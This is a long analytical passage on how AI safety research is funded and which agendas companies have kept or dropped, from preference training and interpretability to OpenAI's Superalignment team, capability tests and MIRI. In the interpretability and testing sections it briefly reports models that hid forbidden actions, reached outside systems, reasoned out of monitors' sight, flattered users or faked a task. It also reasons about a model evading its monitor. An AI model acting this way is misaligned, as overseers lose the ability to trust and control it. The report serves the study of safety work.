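| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 34 | 38 | 20 |

If the three companies kept up their early 2026 rate, they would publish 48 such papers that year, more than twice as many as in 2023. Over the whole period, Meta published nine and Alibaba four. The list has none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

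The four companies that published no research on extreme risks also sell language models, so they too gain from helpful products and lose from scandals. If commercial motives were enough to produce such research, these companies should have published at least a little. They may do some privately, and most of them are smaller than the three leading companies. Still, the difference suggests that company leaders' convictions, or the habits of the researchers they hired, matter more than a purely commercial explanation implies.

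In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Lennart Finke tried to measure what share of each company's research concerns safety. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He used a language model to classify each item as safety research or not from its title, then fitted a curve to each company's share over time. Anthropic's share fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly.

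The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, but it may not be real. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which the program had not searched. Safety also looks like a smaller part of Google DeepMind's work because the company publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots. The uncertainty ranges for the companies overlapped or nearly did. The most serious objection was that companies seldom publish research that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders can't calculate safety's share of all research, even if they count the safety papers accurately.

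Staff numbers would avoid some of these problems, but companies don't publish them in a comparable form. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson estimated safety staffing at the leading companies and wrote that the investment looked like "a rounding error" beside the money for making systems more powerful. Her estimate depends heavily on who counts as safety staff, since the same engineer may make a model both safer and more useful.

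Academic safety research, like company research, concentrates on a few subjects. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 academic conference papers on safety from 2020 to 2025. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72 percent of them. The three largest categories in Delaney and colleagues' study made up 75 percent. The categories don't match exactly, but the similarity weakens the idea that commercial motives alone explain the pattern. Nearly 94 percent of the conference papers used automated measurements, so researchers everywhere may prefer problems on which a computer can score their progress.

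### When safety work also raises capability

Some research improves both a model's safety and its general abilities, and companies have an obvious reason to prefer it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks, the standard tests for scoring models, measure anything separate from ability. The paper used "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

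They first took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. A statistical method called principal component analysis combined these into one capability score per model, weighting the tests so that the score captured as much of the difference between models as possible. It captured 71 percent. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation (without ties) is

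1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings give a correlation of 100 percent, and opposite rankings give −100 percent. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, the squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80 percent.

Higher scores mean safer behaviour in all of these examples:

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Correlation with capability |
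|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| TAP attacks | Refuse harmful requests in disguise | −43% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid echoing the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

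Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked capability, so a company could raise its score on these simply by training a larger model. Three of them were hardly distinguishable from capability tests, which had an average correlation of about 68 percent with one another.

A well-calibrated model is right on 70 percent of the questions on which it is 70 percent confident. How strongly calibration correlates with accuracy can depend on the measure used. The Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, because it also rewards a model for answering more questions correctly. A measure that isolates errors in confidence had a correlation of only 20 percent.

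Ren and colleagues blamed safetywashing on people assuming that anything a safety team publishes is safety research, companies wanting good publicity, and researchers describing ordinary work as safety research to win grants. Because grants are part of the cause, outside funders can encourage safetywashing too. Drawing on Sutton's Bitter Lesson, Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to leave alone the problems that larger models will solve anyway and work on those that will remain or get worse.

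Most of the paper's authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, and some had helped create benchmarks that the paper classified as distinct from capability. But some had also helped create ETHICS, which did badly, so the test does not simply favour their own work.

In the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a LessWrong post about the paper, one of the researchers conceded that a high correlation between capability and safety scores can mislead. If all models score between 50 and 53 percent on a safety test, their ranking may follow capability perfectly even though capability hardly improves the score. A new technique that raised the score to 80 percent would then be a real advance.

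A low correlation doesn't guarantee quality either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same capability label usually ranked models in similar ways. Those labelled as tests of refusal, bias or safety detection often did not, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. A company could therefore choose a "refusal" test on which its model scores well without saying anything false. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) studied agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It asked whether a model's score for judging dangerous actions can stand in for a score on how it acts, which Ren and colleagues had not tested.

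*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in agents, gives more reason for hope. It reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability considerably more than general improvement would predict. Greater capability doesn't necessarily make a model safer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5 is far better than the company's early model GPT-2 by ordinary standards but could be less safe, because it can help with weapons that GPT-2 could not have described.

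Dual-purpose research is still useful. Preference training reduced offensive and harmful answers, and its commercial value has kept it well funded, much as measurable savings kept HNC's fraud research going. The complaint is about how much credit its funders deserve for supporting safety, and whether anyone else needs to pay for it.

### Would the company have paid anyway?

Whether a grant adds to safety research or displaces company spending matters most to donors in the effective altruism movement, who look for the places where an extra dollar does the most good. A company may already plan to fund defences against misuse because its customers demand them. If a foundation pays for such defences and publishes the results, the company can spend less of its own money, and the total amount of research grows little.

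Let G be the grant and d the fraction of it by which companies cut their own spending on the same problem. The grant adds

G × (1 − d)

to total spending on that problem. Suppose that a foundation has $2 million. Companies badly want better defences against misuse, and they respond to a grant there by spending $1.6 million less, so d is 0.8 and the grant adds $400,000. In multi-agent safety they had planned to spend very little and cut only $200,000, so the same grant adds $1.8 million. These figures are invented, but they show how a foundation could get 4.5 times as much extra research from the neglected field.

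The neglected field is the better choice only if its research does enough good. If a dollar spent on defences against misuse did five times as much good as a dollar spent on multi-agent safety, the defences would still be the better choice. Companies may also have ignored a field because it is unpromising. Delaney and colleagues said that their study could not identify good grants by itself, because they had not judged which approaches were likely to succeed.

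Several replies dispute the value of d. The simplest is that company research and outside research are different goods even when they share a name. One commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* suspected that alignment needs "really focused attention" and that people with other aims would not help much with its core problems. If so, a company's robustness work is a poor substitute for a foundation's.

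Safety evaluations are the best example of work worth funding from outside even though companies have every reason to fund it themselves. A company also has a reason to make its tests easy to pass, and outside funding adds independence that the company can't supply. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommended outside money for evaluations regardless of what companies spent, and warned that testing firms paid by the companies could also be tempted to go easy on them.

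Outside money may also attract company money. If research funded by a $2 million grant shows that a method works, and companies then spend another $1 million on it, d is −0.5 and the grant has raised total funding by $3 million. Delaney and colleagues expected control to develop this way.

What a company does with the money it saves also matters. It might spend the $1.6 million on a neglected safety agenda, if its leaders care about one, or on training a more capable model. Donors can't easily tell which, because companies don't publish such budgets.

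A more radical version of the argument is that research that prevents small failures could delay the laws that would prevent large ones, because visible failures make companies and governments take risks seriously. Some donors conclude that they should pay for political advocacy, or for ways to verify international agreements, because companies have little reason to fund either. But small failures also hurt people, and a scandal may not produce a good law. The argument also fails once systems are capable enough that the first serious failure could be irreversible.

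Nobody has measured d for any safety agenda, which weakens the displacement argument. The value of d also changes over time. Companies spend more on a problem themselves when accidents or new laws make it more expensive for them, so a grant that was valuable two years earlier becomes partly redundant.

### Payers outside the companies

The field is small enough for a single grant programme to matter. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety at 620, including those at companies. If each cost $250,000 a year, including equipment and computer time, which is only a guess, the field would cost about $155 million a year.

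Foundations pay for much of the work outside companies. The largest, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. That would pay for 160 people for a year at the same guessed cost per person.

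Among the five companies and six American universities that Strauss and colleagues studied, the universities took part in more safety and reliability papers than the companies did, 795 to 383. Research on bias had become almost entirely academic. Professors can pursue subjects that embarrass companies, but they can't easily see how people use the products, because the companies keep those records. Researchers outside HNC had the same difficulty seeing card transactions.

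Some companies reduce this problem by supporting outside research. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship with funding and mentors, and both Anthropic and OpenAI usually give outside researchers up to about $1,000 in credit to use their models. The institute also lists a Google DeepMind fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, though it cites a third-party directory for that figure. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai publish few or no papers on extreme risks, but they release the weights of many models, so researchers can study them without asking permission.

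Governments can fund agendas that no company wants. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims for mathematical guarantees of safety. The programme falls under safety by design, one of the three areas that Delaney and colleagues expected to lag, and is several times larger than most grants in the field. By the displacement argument, this is a good use of money. But the research may not succeed, and some reviewers of Delaney and colleagues' study considered the goal especially ambitious.

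#### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Safety research outside companies has already lost a major sponsor. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried and others at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, preventing pandemics and other causes. In November FTX could not repay its customers and filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund's staff resigned, saying the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

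Suppose that a research group needs $100,000 a month and gets $80,000 from such a fund and the rest from a university. If the group has $300,000 in the bank when the fund fails, the money lasts less than four months. If the sponsor is bankrupt, its creditors may also ask the group to return grant money it has already spent. In 2023 FTX's bankruptcy lawyers sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million it had received.

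FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic in exchange for shares. The bankruptcy managers could recover the investment's value by selling those shares to other investors, so Anthropic kept the cash. The research groups had nothing comparable to sell. FTX's collapse was not evidence about the quality of the research it had funded, and it was even more sudden than DARPA's withdrawal from Thinking Machines.

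#### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project spreads this risk over more sponsors. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million for independent research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as people intend. The project's partners included Canadian and British public bodies, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. One of the Canadian partners was CIFAR, which had supported Hinton's network of neural-network researchers. In February 2026 OpenAI added $7.5 million (roughly £5.6 million), more than a third of the original sum.

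With several sponsors, the project could survive the loss of any one of them. But the sponsors are not fully independent, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all depend on continued investment in AI. A fall in that investment could reduce both their contributions and the budgets of their own safety teams. The public bodies and foundations would then have to decide whether to make up the difference.

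## Which safety agendas AI companies have kept, changed or dropped

AI companies have rarely announced the end of a safety agenda. More often they have merged its team into another, narrowed its goal or kept its method for a different purpose. The main causes, which often occur together, have been commercial pressure, disappointing results, and disputes over leadership or strategy. Researchers sometimes publish disappointing results, and disputes lead to resignations, but commercial pressure is harder to document because companies seldom admit that they put a product first.

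### Preference training

Preference training began as an answer to a safety problem. A programmer who can't describe a goal exactly may give a system a score that it can raise in unwanted ways. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), at OpenAI and DeepMind, proposed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people should judge the behaviour instead:

1. A program tries out actions in a simulated world.
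2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give scores that agree with the person's choices.
4. The program practises to raise its score, and the person compares new clips.

If the reward model gives two clips the scores R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

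1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

A clip that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance of being picked, and one that leads by two points has an 88 percent chance. When the person picks the clip with the lower score, training changes the weights to reduce or reverse the gap. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

Preference training rewards what people approve of, and people can be wrong. Its inventors described this weakness at once. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

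Within five years OpenAI was using the method in products. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from InstructGPT, a language model trained on such comparisons, to answers from GPT-3, even when InstructGPT was more than 100 times smaller. For the largest version, the preference training took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers and used nearly the same method for ChatGPT that November. By then, several of the people behind the method had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which also used it.

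Commercial demand explains this success better than the other two causes. The results were good, and they didn't need a dispute to spread. But demand also affected which part of the agenda grew. Christiano had wanted to learn how people could supervise systems whose work they could not easily judge. A chatbot company can earn a lot before solving that problem, because its customers can usually tell whether they like an answer.

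In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in trials seemed to like it. Training on human approval had caused a similar problem in 2017, when a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

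Some safety researchers thought preference training had done harm by making language models profitable sooner. Christiano answered them in a 2023 essay, writing that he still stood behind the work and was not persuaded by the arguments that it had been harmful overall.

### Training on written principles

Having people compare answers is slow and expensive, and they have to read a lot of unpleasant text. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaced many of their judgements with a written list of principles. A model answered harmful requests, then criticised and rewrote its answers using a principle from the list. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. Anthropic then had a model pick the better of two answers according to the principles, and used those choices for preference training.

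The agenda has since moved from rules towards character. Anthropic's first public constitution, in May 2023, was a list of short principles from sources including the United Nations' declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service. A much longer one in January 2026 explained the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wanted. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining the company to work on Claude's character and constitution.

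At Anthropic, the same people work on safety and on the product. According to the company's *Alignment* page, the team's researchers look for ways to keep future models honest and harmless, and also develop the ideal "persona" for Claude. Customers notice the persona every time they use the product, so work on it would probably keep some funding even if Anthropic's leaders lost interest in long-term risks.

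It is less clear how far the training carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on older Claude models, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. Training a model directly on similar cases improved its score on the test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it instead to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

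This is encouraging because the most useful training looked least like the test, so the model can't just have memorised the right answers. But a fictional dilemma is still a test, and a model may behave differently when it does real work. Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability researchers were more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed it only in narrow contexts.

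Anthropic has responded to the mixed results with more research, and nobody has proposed dropping the constitution. The company's leaders believe in the approach, and it also helps the product. Either reason would lead Anthropic to keep funding it, so we can't tell from its survival which matters more.

### Interpretability

A language model represents each piece of text as lists of thousands of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. Early researchers hoped to interpret these numbers one neuron at a time, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for several concepts.

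Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate the overlapping concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds an activation x from a large set of learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, and each strength f is zero or positive. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the copy plus λ times the sum of the strengths. The second term penalises using many directions at once, so most strengths end up at zero. Researchers then look at the text that activates each direction and try to name the concept it represents.

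Suppose an activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the available directions are "dog" (1, 0), "car" (0, 1) and "boat" (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reconstruct the activation as 1.2 dogs plus 1.6 cars, with a penalty of 2.8λ, or as two boats, with a penalty of 2λ. Training favors the two boats because their penalty is lower. But the model itself may not use the "boat" concept, which is one reason researchers found it hard to tell how well the method worked.

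#### Google DeepMind's retreat

In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling up sparse autoencoders and studying their basic science as its two main goals. That year it released Gemma Scope, a large, free collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explained in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of training a full set kept most researchers outside industry from using sparse autoencoders. The company said the collection took about 15 percent as much computing power to train as one of the Gemma models.

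The team then tested whether this work helped with a task that mattered to people outside the team, recognising harmful requests to a chatbot. Some of these requests used a "jailbreak", which is text added to trick a model into complying. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who described the test in March 2025, trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen.

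The competing method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in machine learning. It computes a weighted sum of the model's activations and flags the request if the sum is high enough. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on a single autoencoder direction could not fit even the training examples. One that combined about 20 directions did well on familiar kinds of requests but clearly worse on new ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap with the probe.

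A probe given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation also did worse than one given the original, so the autoencoders were probably discarding information that the task needed. The autoencoders did help the team notice that harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team corrected this before the test.

Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but kept them as a tool. They also suspected that the whole field had invested too much in the method. The decision rested on this test and on similar weaknesses that other groups had found. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reported that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at finding faults in data. Neel Nanda, the head of the Google DeepMind team, also helped write that paper, so its evidence was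 not fully independent.

Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the test did not measure what the team thought it did. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better detectors, because a detector that depends on a few clear concepts does not necessarily work better on new cases. He saw the result as evidence against interpretability in general for this task, and as little evidence about sparse autoencoders in particular. Nanda replied that people cared about detecting harmful intent, and that good uses should not be so hard to find if the method was as powerful as its supporters had hoped. Marks is probably right about the test, but a company deciding how to spend its researchers' time also has to consider how hard it has been to find good uses for the method.

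Later work mostly supported the move away from sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features so that they could check what the autoencoders found against the true features, which are unknown in real models. Most of the autoencoders they tried recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

By December 2025 the change had spread to the team's whole strategy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that the team could test on current models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda admitted that he hadn't learned much from the first half of 2024, when the team was improving scores that might not mean anything. The team now aims to find an objective test within about two weeks of starting to explore an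 idea. In early 2026 it reported that its research had helped Google put probes, the low-compute alternative from the 2025 test, into Gemini to catch misuse.

Disappointing results best explain this change. The team published the failed test, kept its leader and argued about the conclusions in public. Commercial pressure may have influenced the team's choice of task, since a chatbot company needs to detect harmful requests, but no one involved has said that managers demanded the change.

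#### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic committed itself to interpretability more publicly than any other company. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also thought interpretability could become a commercial advantage in industries that have to explain their decisions.

On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had largely moved away from its long-term aim of explaining a network completely. The team now favours work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The change reflects both disappointing results and urgent demand. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were working better. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its products,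 though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

The demand arose because the company's own Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and the team had to help find out why. Companies also rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour, but this is becoming less dependable. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

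The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before, also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. Because an outside body shares the concern, Anthropic is less likely to have invented it to excuse a commercial decision. But Anthropic sells Claude and also needs to reassure customers after an incident. The same research serves both purposes, and the public record doesn't show how much each one mattered.

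Neither company has abandoned its tools. An Anthropic newsletter, *Circuits Updates* (2026), called sparse autoencoders valuable in June 2026 and presented a new variant.

Outside the large companies, the interpretability start-up Goodfire also pursues the ambitious goal of full understanding. Nick Cammarata, who works there, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers never needed to untangle networks, because most neurons are readable with better tools. He estimates that in one modern language model roughly 90 percent of neurons, counting their positive and negative sides separately, have one main job. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one job. If he is right, the retreat from full understanding was a response to a poor tool rather than to an impossible goal. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that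 Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Preference training depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to prepare for systems too capable for people to judge. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper on preferences, led it. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years, chiefly by building an AI system that could do alignment research. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

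The promise was less generous than it sounded, because the 20 percent was based only on OpenAI's computing power in 2023. If that power had tripled every year, the promised amount would have been less than 7 percent of the total after one year and about 2 percent after two. OpenAI also didn't specify in the announcement whether the team would get the whole 20 percent throughout the four years or a quarter of it each year.

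The team's best-known experiment used a weak model as a stand-in for human supervisors. The researchers had a model at about the level of GPT-2 label examples, with many mistakes, and trained the far more capable GPT-4 on those labels. They measured how much of GPT-4's lead survived:

recovered share = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is GPT-4's score when it learns from correct labels. For example, with a supervisor score of 60, a student score of 84 and a ceiling of 90, the student recovers 24 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, or 80 percent. The best method recovered nearly 80 percent on language tasks. But the researchers usually recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, even though preference training was the method they hoped to replace or extend.

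The paper came out in December 2023. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team, less than a year into its four-year plan. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. Leike, however, said publicly that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team had never received anything close to its 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests.

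Disappointing results are an unlikely cause, because the team had published promising early results only five months before. A leadership dispute did play a part, since Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and his position at the company never recovered. But Leike's quarrel was largely about how much attention and equipment should go to products, so in his case the dispute and the commercial pressure were nearly the same thing. Fortune's sources were anonymous and OpenAI has never published the team's allocation, so there is no way to measure how much each cause contributed.

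The agenda continued at both OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work. In June 2024 the company published a large study of sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, which listed Sutskever and Leike among its authors although both had left. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI to lead research on the same questions, including automated alignment research. Schulman followed him there in August. He wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment, but that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. This contradicts Leike's account, although Schulman left on friendlier terms and had reason to avoid criticizing the company.

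OpenAI later closed two more teams whose names suggested a concern with safety:

| Team | Main job | Closed | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people | May 2024 | Other research teams, and Anthropic |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very capable AI | October 2024 | The chief economist's group and other teams |
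| Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | February 2026 | Other teams; its head became "chief futurist" |

OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams had little to do with technical research, so counting their closures gives a misleading picture of the company's alignment budget. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, said he was leaving mainly to publish more freely and work independently. He also thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for the technology it was building. OpenAI described the closure of Mission Alignment as an ordinary reorganisation. No resignations or failed results contradict that account, but their absence doesn't confirm it.

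OpenAI still funds alignment research but now ties it more closely to the models it is training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) lists alignment research, secure research environments and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning as ways to make the company's next models safe.

### Capability tests and safety cases

Testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer system, became a much larger agenda in 2023. In July, leading companies made public commitments on safety. A UK government paper lists model evaluations and red-teaming among the processes behind these commitments. The companies then wrote rules that tied model releases to test results. Anthropic published its policy in September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December (OpenAI,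 2025).

These rules create a regular need for the tests inside the company. Under the current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't release a model with "High" capability in a tracked area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A group of senior staff advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders decide. Both need test results to do this, so every new model requires another round of testing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests models, lists elements that the policies share, including set times for testing and a promise not to underestimate what a model can do.

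Competition increases demand for the tests this agenda produces but leaves less time for each one, because companies release models more often. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, while testers of GPT-4 had had months. OpenAI said that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. The agenda as a whole was not in danger, but the people inside the company who used the test results wanted them quickly.

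The same month, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its framework. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both changes weakened the demand for safety research that the company's own rules created. Legal requirements later restored some of what the company had removed. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, and it covers harmful manipulation. It also covers some models used only inside the company, where the risk is that a model might get around its overseers.

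Test results have also strengthened the agenda, because the tests began to detect what they were designed to detect. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that in December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level. By August 2026 it had early evidence that its Astra model might be "Critical" in cybersecurity. An unreleased model had also reached outside systems during an internal test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it improved its safeguards. A company loses valuable time during such a pause, so the pause is better evidence of the rules' influence than the number of tests.

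The next step is a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have relied on such arguments for decades. To justify training a new model, a company might argue that the model can't cause harm outside the company because it has no internet access and a second system monitors its actions. If the isolation fails in one run out of 100 and the monitor misses one dangerous act out of 20, both fail in one run out of 2,000, provided the failures are independent. But a model clever enough to escape its isolation may also be good at fooling the monitor, so the real figure could be close to one in 100. Much of the research behind a safety case tests whether its defences fail together.

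OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, said companies should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings surprises that aircraft engineers don't face. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. These reviews create at least two fixed points per model when someone needs safety researchers' work.

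Anthropic sets its researchers goals with deadlines. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 it promised to build an internal method for breaking its own defences against chemical and biological misuse by January 2027. The method had to find problems at least as serious as those found by all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The company finished in October, after comparing its automated system with reward programmes that had run from April to September. Anthropic judged its own success, but a target with a deadline and a benchmark is easier to check than a promise to do research.

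Testing also has uses beyond the next release. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* says the team's mission is to produce evidence of new risks for officials and others outside the company, and to build early defences. Such work also improves a company's reputation with outsiders. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI ran a broad range of tests and worked with external testers, although Anthropic had the best overall grade.

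The tests help companies sell models to governments and cautious customers, they have found real dangers, and people who disagree about almost everything else in AI safety tend to support them. Because all three causes favor the tests, it is impossible to tell from the record which one keeps them funded.

### Mathematical theories of agency

One safety agenda never had users inside the AI companies. From the early 2010s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, tried to work out mathematically how an ideal agent should reason and choose. Its researchers feared that nobody could make a very capable system safe without a theory of what it was doing.

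A real agent is part of the world, although standard theories treat it as standing outside. Because it is smaller than the world, it can't hold a complete model of everything, itself included. This causes problems when, for example, an agent wants to build a successor but will do so only if it can prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. If the successor reasons by the same rules, the agent has to prove its own rules sound. Results by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb show that no consistent system of the relevant kind can do that.

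MIRI's most admired result, logical induction (2016), concerned uncertainty about mathematics. An agent that has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi should give each possible digit a probability of about one in ten, even though only one is correct. MIRI described a method that treats such probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount. The method is far too slow to use in practice, and it was never meant as a product.

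Donors funded this work. Coefficient Giving gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research, and $3.75 million the next year, after MIRI's work on logical induction had impressed an outside reviewer. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million. A lack of money alone therefore doesn't explain why MIRI later changed course.

MIRI says it changed its agenda because of disappointing results and a change in strategy. In 2018 it announced a second line of research, with more engineering, and kept most of it secret. At the end of 2020 it wrote that this effort had "largely failed", in the sense that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. In January 2024 it said that it now thought alignment research in general was very unlikely to succeed before AI became dangerous, and that it would put policy and public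 communication first, aiming for an international halt to the development of AI more capable than people. Later that year it parted with its agent theory group, and some of the researchers continued independently.

Disappointing results are hard to separate from strategy in this case. MIRI's leaders thought the mathematics was too slow, though MIRI did not say it was wrong or worthless. Their judgement depended as much on how fast the companies were moving as on what the theorists had achieved. Someone who expected very capable AI to take another fifty years could have looked at the same results and continued the work.

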